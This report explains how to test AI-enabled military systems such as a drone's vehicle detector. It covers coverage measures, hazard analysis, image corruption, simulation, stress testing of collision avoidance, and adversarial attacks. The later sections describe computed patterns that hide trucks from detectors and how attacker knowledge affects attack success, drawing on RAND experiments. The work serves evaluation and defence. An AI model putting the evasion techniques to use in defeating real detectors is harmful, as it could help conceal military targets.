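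For the drone, an evaluator runs an image through the detector and records the outputs of some of its artificial neurons, the simple computing units that make up the network. This list of numbers is the activation trace. The evaluator also records a trace for every training image. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes two ways to turn the traces into a surprise score. The first estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new trace, and a low density means high surprise. The second uses distances between traces. In Kim and colleagues' version, the surprise is a / b, where a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the class that the model predicts, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace of any other class.

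Suppose the detector reports a vehicle in a new image. The image's trace lies 2 units from the nearest "vehicle" trace, and that trace lies 8 units from the nearest "no vehicle" trace. The surprise is 2/8, or 0.25. If the distances were 6 and 4, the surprise would be 1.5, and the image would be much less like the vehicles in the training data. Evaluators can divide the range of surprise scores into bands and calculate the share of bands that contain at least one test image.

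Near-duplicates of training frames make poor tests because they are too familiar. A picture of a ship at sea is also a poor test, because it is so unusual that a failure would have little bearing on the drone's job. But an automatic limit on how unusual an image can be could also exclude snow scenes if the training data contain none. It is safer to use the domain description to decide which images are too unusual to include.

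Surprise scores also miss differences that the model ignores. If the detector recognises trucks by their shadows, an unfamiliar truck with a familiar shadow may get a low score. The scores change whenever developers retrain the model, and calculating them requires access to its internals, which government testers don't always have. Other measures need only the data. For instance, the guidebook recommends using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most, to check whether synthetic data resemble real data. Evaluators could compare training and test images the same way, although the result would depend on which image features they analysed.

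### Do coverage measures predict failures?

Researchers first tried to adapt code coverage, which in ordinary software is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) lists line and branch coverage among the criteria inadequate for machine learning. A neural network executes nearly the same code for every image, so one picture of a truck can give almost full line coverage. DeepXplore, a testing method from 2017, instead used neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

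The evidence for neuron coverage is poor. Zenan Li and colleagues argued that such measures do not correlate with a model's errors on natural inputs. They also argued that dividing neuron outputs into ranges creates a space with few natural inputs and many adversarial ones. A tester could therefore raise coverage by adding images that no camera would take. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage and found that the resulting tests detected fewer defects and looked less natural.

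Cody and colleagues present their experiment as a rebuttal of Li's group, but it concerns coverage of the data, not neurons. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map that a second neural network made of the images. They counted an image as "covered" if all six pairs of its factor values occurred in the upright data.

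| Rotation | Test pairs absent from upright data | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, images with a new pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 7% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 10% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 75° | 7% | 20% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 9% | 17% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did worse on images with a new pair, so coverage helped identify the harder images. But it did not show which images the network would get right. At 90 degrees, about two thirds of the images were covered, and the network got only 21% of those right.

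The dataset-level figure was even less useful. The share of test pairs absent from the upright data was 7% at both 15 and 75 degrees of rotation, although accuracy fell from 95% to 20% between those angles. The correlation Cody and colleagues report uses the reverse comparison, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated data, which rose from 4% at 15 degrees to 28% at 90. Evaluators should therefore calculate both shares.

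The result also depended on the fourth factor. In initial experiments without it, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a digit barely changes its ink or its loops. The drone's evaluators would have the same problem if they left weather off their list, because coverage could stay the same when the detector went from June to January.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding by Lanus and colleagues that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the dataset. Kim and colleagues showed that retraining on inputs chosen by surprise score improved accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%.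 This supports using surprise to choose training data, but it is weaker evidence that a test set with a good spread of scores will expose the failures that matter. On present evidence, coverage measures are good for finding gaps in a test set but are a poor basis for predicting how the model will perform.

### Matching real frequencies

Covering every pair of conditions also doesn't account for how often each condition occurs, and an overall score depends on the mix of cases. In Wiesbrock's example, software that tells dogs from cats is right about 85% of dogs and 95% of cats. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 100 dogs and 900 cats, but 86% on one of 900 dogs and 100 cats. With Germany's ratio of three dogs to four cats, its accuracy is 90.7%.

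Wiesbrock attaches probabilities to the ontology and draws test cases at random from the resulting distribution. The main difficulty is that conditions depend on one another, and a full table of joint probabilities would be too large to write or maintain. Modellers therefore enter only the overall frequency of each condition, which they can often get from public records, and simple rules about dependence. Software then computes joint probabilities that fit both.

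Suppose, for example, that 60% of days are warm, 40% are cold, and it snows on 10% of all days. If temperature and snow were independent, 6% of days would be both warm and snowy. Under a rule that it never snows on warm days, the full 10% of days with snow are cold.

| | Snow | No snow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm | 0% | 60% |
| Cold | 10% | 30% |

The overall frequencies are unchanged, and the chance of snow on a cold day is now 10/40, or 25%. For looser relationships, such as the tendency for afternoons to be warmer, modellers specify a curve and an amount of random noise. The software then finds joint probabilities that fit the curve as closely as the overall frequencies and the noise allow.

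Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic train operation, where a detector must recognise signals and obstacles near the track. The model includes the type of line, the shape of the track, weather, signals, stations, woods and roads with moving cars. A rule makes high-speed lines likely to have longer, straighter sections than urban ones. Each random draw produces an abstract scene, described in words such as "fast" for the train. The program then picks a number from the range assigned to each word, for example 87 km/h from a range of 50 to 150. A simulator can turn the resulting scene into images.

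The resulting score is only as representative as the model. Wiesbrock's demonstration leaves out that drivers tend to slow down near a crossing, and it treats many frequencies as equal for simplicity. He reports that even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in earlier experiments, but a detailed trial on a real AI system, with a comparison against conventional methods, has not yet been done. Modeling is harder for weapons because no records show where a future enemy will position its vehicles.

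Combinatorial selection and random sampling can give very different scores for the same detector. Suppose it finds 90% of vehicles in clear weather and rain, but only 30% in snow. Three of the nine flights in the pairwise table are in snow, so with equal numbers of vehicles on each flight, recall would be 70%. In a region where 5% of the vehicles are in snow, recall would be 87%, which is the better forecast for that region. But a random sample of 400 vehicles from that region would include only about 20 in snow, and perhaps one in snow at night from a shallow angle.

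Wiesbrock says that combinatorial results are not valid without information about how often the conditions occur. This is right when testers use the results to estimate accuracy in use, but too strict when they are looking for faults. The guidebook's questions for validating data include whether the data "fully cover the intended mission space" and whether they are statistically representative. A dataset can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

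Evaluators can also convert one kind of result into the other if they know how often each condition occurs in use. Weighting the results of the nine flights by those frequencies changes the 70% to 87%. This works only for conditions that the test set contains. If a condition is common in use but rare in the tests, the estimate depends heavily on a few images and needs more data to be reliable.

Evaluators can also fix one condition and draw everything else at its natural frequency. Wiesbrock proposes this for a detector of people on railway tracks that misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people once in fifty million. If the two groups were equally common, the average miss rate would be about one in a hundred million. That could meet the requirement even though the detector missed dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Testing each group separately would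 expose the difference. For the drone, evaluators could fix the weather as snow and draw terrain, time of day and angle as they occur on snowy days to get a realistic estimate of recall in snow.

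## Where do edge cases come from?

A table of combinations leaves out any condition that nobody listed, such as mud on the drone's lens. To find such cases, evaluators can analyse how the system might cause harm, look through field records, alter existing images, or use software to search a simulator. They also need the correct answer for each case, which only some of these methods provide without extra work.

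### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to work out how a system could cause harm even if none of its parts breaks. Analysts treat the system as a set of controllers, both people and software, that send commands and receive feedback. The defence department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion to the AI guidebook, gives four steps:

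1. Define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses to prevent, such as a crash or a failed mission.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller fails to give it, gives it at all, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
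4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act in that way.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) works through the example of an uncrewed aircraft that lands itself. The unsafe control action is aborting a landing when fuel is too low for another attempt. The aircraft's software can't directly measure crosswind at the landing site, so it estimates the crosswind from how far the aircraft slips sideways at altitude. If the wind is strong higher up and light at the surface, the software will abort a landing that would have been safe. The remote operator, who has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, expects the aircraft to land and so doesn't order a forced landing in time.

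This scenario can serve directly as a test case, with low fuel, strong wind at altitude, light wind below, and an operator who sees only the normal displays. The analysis also provides the correct answer, which is that the aircraft should land. A table of conditions with a single row for "wind" would not have produced this case.

Bowers and Thomas also describe using STPA on a real aircraft, the XQ-58A. Neural networks first flew it in July 2023, after learning by trial and error in simulation. Engineers had already added limiters that clipped each of the network's commands to a safe range, an automatic cut-off that disabled the network if the aircraft went too fast or too low, and a way for a remote pilot to disable the network at any time. The analysts assumed that the network "could do anything at any time" and asked whether these protections would be enough. They held three sessions totalling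 11 days, including training.

The team found that the limiters checked each command separately, so a dangerous combination of individually acceptable commands could get through. The limiters also ignored earlier commands, so the network could make the aircraft swing further and further from side to side. The remote pilot's display showed "autonomy mode", which didn't always mean that the network was flying. Engineers couldn't easily change the cut-off's limits, so testers could only check the cut-off by flying the aircraft up to its real limits. According to the autonomy guidebook, the team found 50 new safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The aircraft had by then been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews.

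That is a good result for 11 days' work, although nobody gave a different method the same amount of time. The guidebook warns that the quality of the results depends heavily on who takes part, and that STPA doesn't produce probabilities. STPA is also better at finding dangerous situations around a learned component than at finding the inputs that will cause it to make errors. For the drone, analysts might realise that a false mark is most dangerous when the video link has just frozen, but they would be unlikely to work out which farm buildings the detector mistakes for trucks.

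### Field data

Units that already use the drone, or a similar one, will have met situations that no analyst would think of. Evaluators can read incident reports and ask operators when they overruled the detector. The footage from an incident becomes the test case, and the investigation often establishes what was there. The main weakness is that people report only the errors they notice, so if the detector and the operator both missed a truck, there will be no report.

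Most footage isn't linked to an incident. A month of flights might produce a million frames, of which evaluators can label only 2,000, so they need a way to pick frames that the detector probably gets wrong.

One way to find edge cases is to run a second detector and keep the frames on which the two disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. If each detector misses 10% of trucks and their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of trucks, so the comparison reveals 90% of each detector's misses. But detectors trained on similar images tend to make similar mistakes. If they share 80% of their misses, the comparison reveals only the other 20%.

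Another way is to keep frames on which the detector is uncertain. Many models output a probability for each possible answer, and a frame scored 52% "vehicle" and 48% "no vehicle" is worth a look. However, a network can also be confidently wrong about an image unlike anything in its training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, therefore combine two scores. They take the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before its final layer, and estimate how densely the training images of each class cluster around that point:

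density for class c = η / (V × r^d)

Here r is the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image of class c, where k is a fixed fraction η of the number of training images in that class. d is the number of values in the list, and V is a constant that depends only on d. A short distance means a high density.

In a simplified case with d = 2 and equal numbers of training images in each class, suppose one frame has r = 2.0 for "vehicle" and r = 2.2 for "no vehicle". The densities are in the ratio 1/4 to 1/4.84, which makes "vehicle" only 55% likely, so the frame is ambiguous. A second frame has distances of 10 and 40. "Vehicle" is 94% likely, but the density of vehicle images around this frame is 1/25 of that around the first, so the frame is atypical. A tester who looked only for ambiguity would skip it.

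Li, Chen and colleagues compared their method with 23 others on six image and text benchmarks, each in clean, corrupted and deliberately attacked versions. Their method was the best at ranking inputs the model got wrong near the top of the list in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and second best in the other four. They also cite studies in which surprise scores, like those of Kim and colleagues, did not correlate with finding faults. Their method requires the training data and access to the model's internals, and people still have to label the selected inputs.

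Like other deliberately hard cases, these frames don't show how often the detector will fail in use, so evaluators should also label a random sample. The chosen frames may also be easy for a retrained detector with different weaknesses.

### Altered images

Adding snow to a picture with software is much easier than waiting for winter to photograph it. The best-known test set made this way is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They started with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and wrote programs to corrupt them in 15 ways.

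| Group | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five levels of severity. Gaussian noise, for example, adds a random number to every pixel, and the severity sets how large those numbers tend to be. The 15 corruptions together give 75 altered copies of each photograph, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on them and supplied four other corruptions for tuning. According to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), they also released a companion, ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model's answer stays stable as an image changes slightly.

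An altered image keeps the label of the original, so nobody has to label 3.75 million pictures. But the label no longer fits if the alteration removes what it describes. With enough blur, a distant truck becomes a grey smear that no person could identify, and it would be unfair to penalize a model for missing it. Evaluators can show people a sample of the altered images to find out how much alteration makes objects unrecognizable.

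The other question is whether the corruptions resemble conditions the system will meet. *TestifAI* (2026) matches each alteration it applies to pictures of German traffic signs with a real condition. Darkening represents night or shadow, Gaussian blur represents poor focus, and codec errors represent faults in video transmission. Sometimes the standard lists omit the important conditions. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (2026) concerns cameras that stop an industrial saw when a hand comes near the blade. The important conditions there are gloves, sawdust and glare from metal, none of which resembles generic noise or blur. ImageNet-C does include snow, but only as falling flakes in front of the scene. It doesn't bury a truck's wheels or whiten its roof, changes that would probably cause the drone's detector more trouble.

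The US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a suite of software libraries for testing AI models, initially those that classify images or detect objects in them. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* lists Terminus for splitting data into training, validation and test sets, RealLabel for finding wrong labels, and two packages for testing models against deliberate attacks. It also lists the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which the company Kitware develops, for testing them under natural conditions. According to Kitware, the toolkit is meant for test engineers who have to check a developer's claims without seeing the model or its training data.

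The toolkit is distinctive because it can alter images according to the physics of a camera. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* describes how users can vary the focal length, aperture, pixel size, and how efficiently the sensor converts light into a signal. Suppose the drone's camera has a 20 mm lens and pixels 4 micrometres wide. From a height of 200 metres, each pixel covers 200 × 0.000004 / 0.02 = 0.04 metres of ground, so a five-metre truck is 125 pixels long. With a 10 mm lens, the same truck would be about 62 pixels long. A tester can therefore estimate how a cheaper camera would affect recall before anybody buys one. Testers can only simulate a camera that records less detail than the original, because software can't recover detail that the original never recorded.

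The tester then increases the alteration step by step and plots the results. If recall falls from 85% to 80% to 74%, the detector degrades gradually, and operators can plan for that. If it falls from 85% to 83% to 35%, a small change in conditions could make the detector useless. NRTK's guidance is that users should decide what size of drop matters before they run the test, and keep the settings within the range they expect in operation.

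NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) calls the toolkit's image alterations "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them for certification or to predict real-world performance precisely. One reason is that the toolkit applies effects one after another, whereas haze and sensor noise interact in a real camera. The default settings also assume ordinary colour images, so infrared and radar sensors need their own parameters. In February 2026 the developers were still collecting real degraded images to compare with the altered ones. Version 1.0 came out that April (NRTK, 2026). The toolkit's results are best used to decide which real conditions to film.

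### Generated images and simulation

Generative models can make changes that a simple filter can't. The saw researchers built a tool called SemProbe, in which a tester marks part of a photograph and describes what should be there, such as a glove. An image generator fills in the marked area, and the tool immediately reruns the hand detector and shows how its confidence has changed. The hand should still be in the picture, so the correct answer should stay the same. But the generator might distort or remove the hand, so somebody has to check each picture.

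In a simulator, evaluators build the whole scene, so they have the exact position of every truck. The autonomy guidebook recommends automatic domain randomization, in which software varies the lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise to produce far more scenes than people could write. It warns that a subject expert has to set realistic ranges, and that biases in the randomization can skew the results.

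It is hard to show that a detector which fails in simulated snow would also fail in real snow. The AI guidebook says that learned models can be sensitive to features of the data that people would consider irrelevant, so simulated snow might look perfect to a person and still lack some fine texture that the detector relies on. Errors in the timing of sensor inputs can also change the system's behaviour. Live tests usually cover only a small part of the conditions that the simulation covers. Evaluators often most want a simulation for regions where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly, but the guidebook notes that none of the available methods can validate a simulation there.

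Where some real data exist, evaluators can recreate real scenes in the simulator and compare the results scene by scene. Suppose they do this for 100 snow scenes, and the detector misses the truck in 20 real pictures and in 20 simulated ones. If only five scenes are missed in both, the simulation is hardly better than chance at predicting which real scenes the detector will miss, because two random sets of 20 would share four on average. Since the overall miss rates match, the simulation might still give a fair estimate of average recall in snow, but a failure in a simulated scene would be weak evidence of a failure in the same real scene.

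The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time, so the government needs to have bought the rights to that software. They are also slow and expensive. The AI guidebook suggests building several simulations of increasing fidelity and using them alongside live tests. For example, evaluators could run a million scenes in the crudest simulation, repeat the thousand where the system performed worst in a better one, and test the worst ten in real flights.

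### Searching a simulator for failures

A learning program can choose the simulated scenes in place of evaluators. In adaptive stress testing, the program controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as gusts of wind or other pilots' decisions, and learns which sequences of events make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes using this method on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the older system it replaces, TCAS, as a large set of if-then rules, but derived ACAS X's decisions by optimisation over a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Unlike the drone's detector, ACAS X did not learn from labelled examples, but nobody wrote its individual decisions either, so testers can't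 find its mistakes by reading a list of rules.

It isn't enough to find any failure, because a failure is nearly always possible. Another aircraft could swerve into ours at the last second, and no system could prevent the collision. The search therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Let s_t be the state of the simulation at step t, x_t the disturbance at that step, p(x_t | s_t) the probability density of that disturbance, T the final step, and E the set of failure states. The program chooses x_0, x_1, …, x_(T−1) to:

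maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_(T−1) | s_(T−1)), subject to s_T ∈ E

For example, suppose two sequences of ten disturbances both end in a collision. In the first, each disturbance has a probability of 0.5, so the product is about 0.001. In the second, nine have a probability of 0.9 and the last is a manoeuvre with a probability of 0.0001, so the product is about 0.00004. The search scores the first sequence higher because it is about 25 times as likely.

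The program learns from a reward. At each step it receives log p(x_t | s_t), and adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end it gets a bonus if the system failed. If the system didn't fail, the program loses more points the farther apart the aircraft were at their closest, so near misses score better than wide ones. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and mostly explores the promising branches, but occasionally tries neglected ones. Because the US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see, they let the search pick the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so every failure becomes a repeatable test case.

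Failures need no labelling because they are defined by distance. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

| What the search looked for | Starting situations | Situations with a near-collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS X fails, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X fails, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
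| TCAS fails but ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

The 18% comes from starting situations the researchers chose as likely to lead to trouble, and from a program that then searched for ways to cause a collision, so it is not a failure rate. In about six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of roughly 1.7 in 10,000, about a fifth lower than TCAS's. When Lee and colleagues gave random sampling the same computing time as their search, it found no near-collisions.

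In several failures, two aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so the one told to climb started its climb from below the other. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting coordination messages and then the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem and was working on it. The search rediscovered this real fault without any hints, which is decent evidence that the search works.

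The results depend on how realistic the simulator is. In this one, the sensors had no noise, pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, and nobody received the early traffic alerts that real pilots get. Some failures required such aggressive flying that the researchers thought them even rarer than their model implied. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that the search can settle on a sequence that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall. Even if it finds the most likely failure, many less probable sequences can still add up to a substantial risk. In the 82 two-aircraft situations where the search found no near-collision, one may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

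Boundary search looks for the conditions at which the system's behaviour changes sharply. Suppose the drone's detector finds a truck when visibility is 1,000 metres and misses it at 200. The program tries 600, then keeps halving the remaining gap, and after five tries it has located the change to within 25 metres. The autonomy guidebook recommends this kind of search for deciding where to spend expensive real-world tests. But halving works only if there is a single boundary. If the detector also fails in a narrow band around 850 metres, this search could miss it, so the program should sample the whole range first.

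Software can also search for changes to a single image. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) describes a program that looks for the smallest, most localised changes that make a detector miss a laptop's screws, mislabel them or report them in the wrong place. Unlike adaptive stress testing, it looks for small changes rather than likely ones, so it may find some that no camera would produce. Its results are therefore closer to attacks than to natural edge cases.

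### Metamorphic testing

When nobody knows the correct answer, testers can use metamorphic testing, which checks relations between outputs. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998 for ordinary software. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that gives two different results has a bug.

For the drone, testers would write down relations like these:

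| Change to the picture | What should happen to the output |
| --- | --- |
| Brighten it slightly | Nothing |
| Shift the scene 50 pixels to the right | Every mark moves 50 pixels to the right |
| Paste a truck into an empty field | One new mark appears and the others stay |
| Thicken the fog | Marks may disappear, but no new ones appear |

Suppose testers brighten 1,000 unlabelled pictures, and the detector gives different answers for the original and brightened versions of 60 of them. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the testers have found at least 60 errors without labelling anything. They can then send those 60 pictures to a person to work out which answers were right.

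The other 940 pairs may still contain errors, so a test of this kind gives a minimum number of errors and never a maximum.

A relation can also be false. An ordinary aerial photograph usually still makes sense when mirrored, but a radar image may not. Radar shadows always fall on the side away from the radar, so flipping the image in that direction produces an impossible scene. A model's error on such an image doesn't necessarily matter.

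The same approach works for models that have no labels. For software that sorts data into groups, the AI guidebook suggests adding a little random noise or converting the data to different units, neither of which should change the groups much.

### Finding the pattern in a pile of failures

Evaluators may end up with thousands of failures and no idea what they have in common. Somebody usually has to look through the pictures and notice that most of them contain, say, wet roads. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, tested whether vision-language models could do this job. These models handle both pictures and text, and some of them convert each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures with similar content get similar numbers.

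The researchers first run the classifier under test and record which pictures it gets wrong. They then compute an embedding for every picture and subtract the average embedding of its class. For the class "Labrador", this should remove most of what makes the picture a Labrador and leave the surroundings, such as snow or a sofa. Next, a clustering program groups pictures with similar remaining embeddings. Finally, GPT-5 mini takes ten pictures from each group and generates a five-word description of what they share.

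| Dataset | Images | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog breeds | 8,040 | Web photographs of 93 breeds |
| Public military vehicles | About 50 for each of 18 types | Mostly clear, centred photographs |
| Ukraine | 289 | Frames from three public videos |
| STORE | 1,813 | Frames from 80 videos made in France and Norway |

Partners in STORE, a European Defence Fund project, filmed military and civilian vehicles from drones and from the ground. They filmed in mild weather with some rain at a military site in Fontevraud-l'Abbaye, France, and in snow near Kongsberg, Norway. The images are not public, so the vision-language models can't have been trained on them.

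The method worked fairly well on dogs. It left 53% of the 887 test pictures ungrouped and sorted the rest into nine groups with mostly sensible descriptions, such as puppies or dogs lying on furniture. The classifier was 90% accurate overall but only 71% accurate on one group of 14 pictures, which GPT-5 mini described as blurred and low-resolution with cluttered backgrounds. A classifier with 90% accuracy would do that badly on 14 random pictures about 4% of the time, so with nine groups to examine, one such result could easily be luck.

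The researchers then planted failures by adding artificial snow, rain, motion blur, a blacked-out section or black bars to each picture, and accuracy fell to 38%. The method now sorted every picture into one of three groups. The first contained almost only pictures with black bars, the second combined snow and rain, and the third combined blur and blacked-out sections. The method therefore detected the planted problems but didn't fully separate them, and it wrongly described the third group as "indoor".

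It did much worse on military vehicles. In the Ukraine data, the classifier scored 44% accuracy on one group of images and between 79% and 100% on the others. Nearly all the images in the low-scoring group came from a single low-quality video, but GPT-5 mini's description mentioned silhouettes, colour and lighting and left out the poor quality. A tester could have found the problem faster by scoring each video separately. Pooling all three military datasets produced 22 groups, but most contained images from only one dataset, and their descriptions largely repeated one another. The researchers did not run a classifier on the STORE images, so the study doesn't show which conditions in France or Norway would cause failures.

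Alblas and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Military vehicles are rarer than dogs in the data vision-language models train on, and their surroundings vary less. If nearly every picture of a particular tank shows it in snow, the average embedding for that tank includes snow, and subtracting the average removes the condition the tester wants to find. They suspect that subtracting an average for each video would work better but haven't tried it. They conclude that the method could speed up an analyst's work but can't yet replace the analyst. For the drone, it would make sense to first compare scores by flight, site and weather, which are already in the records, and then use a vision-language model on the failures those don't explain.

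## How does attacking a learned component differ from testing against an opposing force?

Unlike snow, an enemy can study a detector's weaknesses and exploit them. Armed forces tested weapons against opposing forces long before they used machine learning, and those tests still apply to a system with a learned component. But they rarely reveal weaknesses that come from the way a model learned, so evaluators also need to attack the model directly.

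### Playing the enemy

In the older kind of test, an opposing force plays the enemy, using the enemy's equipment and tactics as far as they are known. For the drone, evaluators might give a platoon one night to find a convoy of six trucks. The opposing force parks the trucks under trees, covers them with nets and jams the radio link. Meanwhile a cyber red team, which attacks computers and networks as an enemy would, tries to break into the ground station and freeze the video. The evaluators mainly want to know whether the platoon found the convoy. The AI guidebook's example is a combat aircraft that has to get through enemy air defences and destroy its targets.

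A test against an opposing force includes everything that could affect whether the mission succeeds. The platoon may still succeed after the detector misses a truck if the operator notices its tyre tracks, or may fail because the radio link drops after the detector has found all six trucks.

However, a whole night of testing produces one result, and a failure can have many causes. The autonomy guidebook warns that testers' assumptions about the enemy's behaviour may not match the real threat. The soldiers in the opposing force are also unlikely to discover that a particular arrangement of coloured squares hides a truck from the detector, because they would need a computer and either the model or a similar one.

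### Attacking the model

To attack the learned component, a tester calculates a change to the input that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The change might be a pattern printed on a sheet and tied to a truck's roof. In the AI guidebook's glossary, such inputs include camouflage that defeats a trained image-recognition model but does not confuse human vision.

| | Opposing force or cyber red team | Attack on the learned component |
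| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The whole system, including its crew | The trained model |
| Attacker's knowledge | What the real enemy probably knows | Whatever the testers choose to allow, up to a full copy of the model |
| Source of the tactics | Intelligence and the enemy's past behaviour | Calculation on the model or a stand-in |
| Unit of trial | A mission or an attempted break-in | An image or a short video |
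| Repeatability | Low, because people, weather and luck vary | High on stored images, lower outdoors |
| Measure of success | Whether the mission succeeded | How often the model still gives the right answer |
| What a pass means | This crew coped with these tactics on these occasions | The attacks that testers tried did not work, given what they let the attacker know and change |

### A net and a printed sheet

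Suppose testers fly the drone past a truck 100 times with the truck under an ordinary camouflage net and 100 times with a sheet on its roof, printed with a pattern computed to fool the detector. The detector marks the truck on 40 of the passes with the net and 10 of those with the sheet. An operator who watches all the video spots the truck on 6 of the 60 passes the detector missed with the net, and on 54 of the 90 it missed with the sheet, because a brightly coloured square stands out in a forest.

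| Passes on which the truck is found, out of 100 | Net | Printed sheet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the detector alone | 40 | 10 |
| By the detector or an operator watching all the video | 46 | 64 |
| By an operator who looks only at the detector's marks | 40 | 10 |

Testing the detector alone suggests that the sheet is the greater danger, but in a mission with an attentive operator, the net is the better disguise. If each operator then has to watch four drones, they may have time to check only the detector's marks, and the sheet becomes the better disguise again.

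It is realistic for analysts to review only what the software detects. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, assumes that analysts work this way and can look at only a small part of the incoming data. Their review catches false alarms, but they never see a truck that the software missed.

The two results also differ in how long they stay valid. The net will probably have a similar effect on the next version of the detector, because it hides part of the truck from any camera. The sheet exploits one set of parameters, so it may do nothing after retraining, but a new sheet computed against the new model works as well as the old one did. If testers only replay old patterns, the retrained detector will look safer than it is.

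### What official documents mean by "adversarial testing"

The AI guidebook of February 2025 defines adversarial testing as "the ML-specific analog" of testing a complete system against enemy attacks, which makes them two separate activities. But the guidebook also uses "search-based adversarial testing" to mean an automated search for any input that the model handles badly, whether or not an enemy could produce it.

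The autonomy guidebook defines adversarial testing as the use of "simulated adversary forces and AI" to find weaknesses and assess their effects. This definition covers both testing against an opposing force and attacking a learned component. For further reading, the guidebook recommends a paper on generating simulator tests for self-driving cars, which involve no enemy. A contractor who has promised "adversarial testing" could therefore deliver any of these three kinds of test, so the contract should specify which one the government wants.

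Manual 5000.101 instead lists what live-fire testing must include: "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider how the data, the model and the sensors give an attacker new ways in. The manual's glossary is clear about data poisoning but not much help with the last three:

- **Evasion** is any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into inaccurate results, which is broad enough to include the ordinary net.
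- **Interrogation** is querying an AI system to obtain information or responses, which is also what its normal users do.
- **Extraction** is the use of AI to retrieve information or features from data, which describes a working system and not an attack on one.

In the AI guidebook, "extraction" means an enemy querying a system to reverse-engineer sensitive information, and the term presumably has the same meaning in the manual. The manual lets testers test the model on its own, including under attack, but requires them to evaluate it as part of the complete system with its human users. A program could therefore skip attacking the model on its own, an inexpensive test from which the opposing force could learn which patterns to use.

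The AI guidebook refers testers to version 3 of the department's cyber-testing guidebook, released in June 2025, for AI-specific cyber risks. An outline in slides from CSIAC (2025) includes appendices on assessing cyber threats and on describing the attack surface, the points where an attacker could enter a system, affect it or take data out.

### RAND's experiments

Zhang and colleagues studied whether an enemy could use such attacks to hide a valuable object from cameras, radar and eavesdropping. They first measured how much the attacker needs to know. They trained a small network to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, such as dogs and trucks, and it got 73% of unaltered images right. The simulated attacker could change every pixel. Without the real model, the attacker trained a stand-in and used it to compute the changes.

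| What the attacker had | Network's accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

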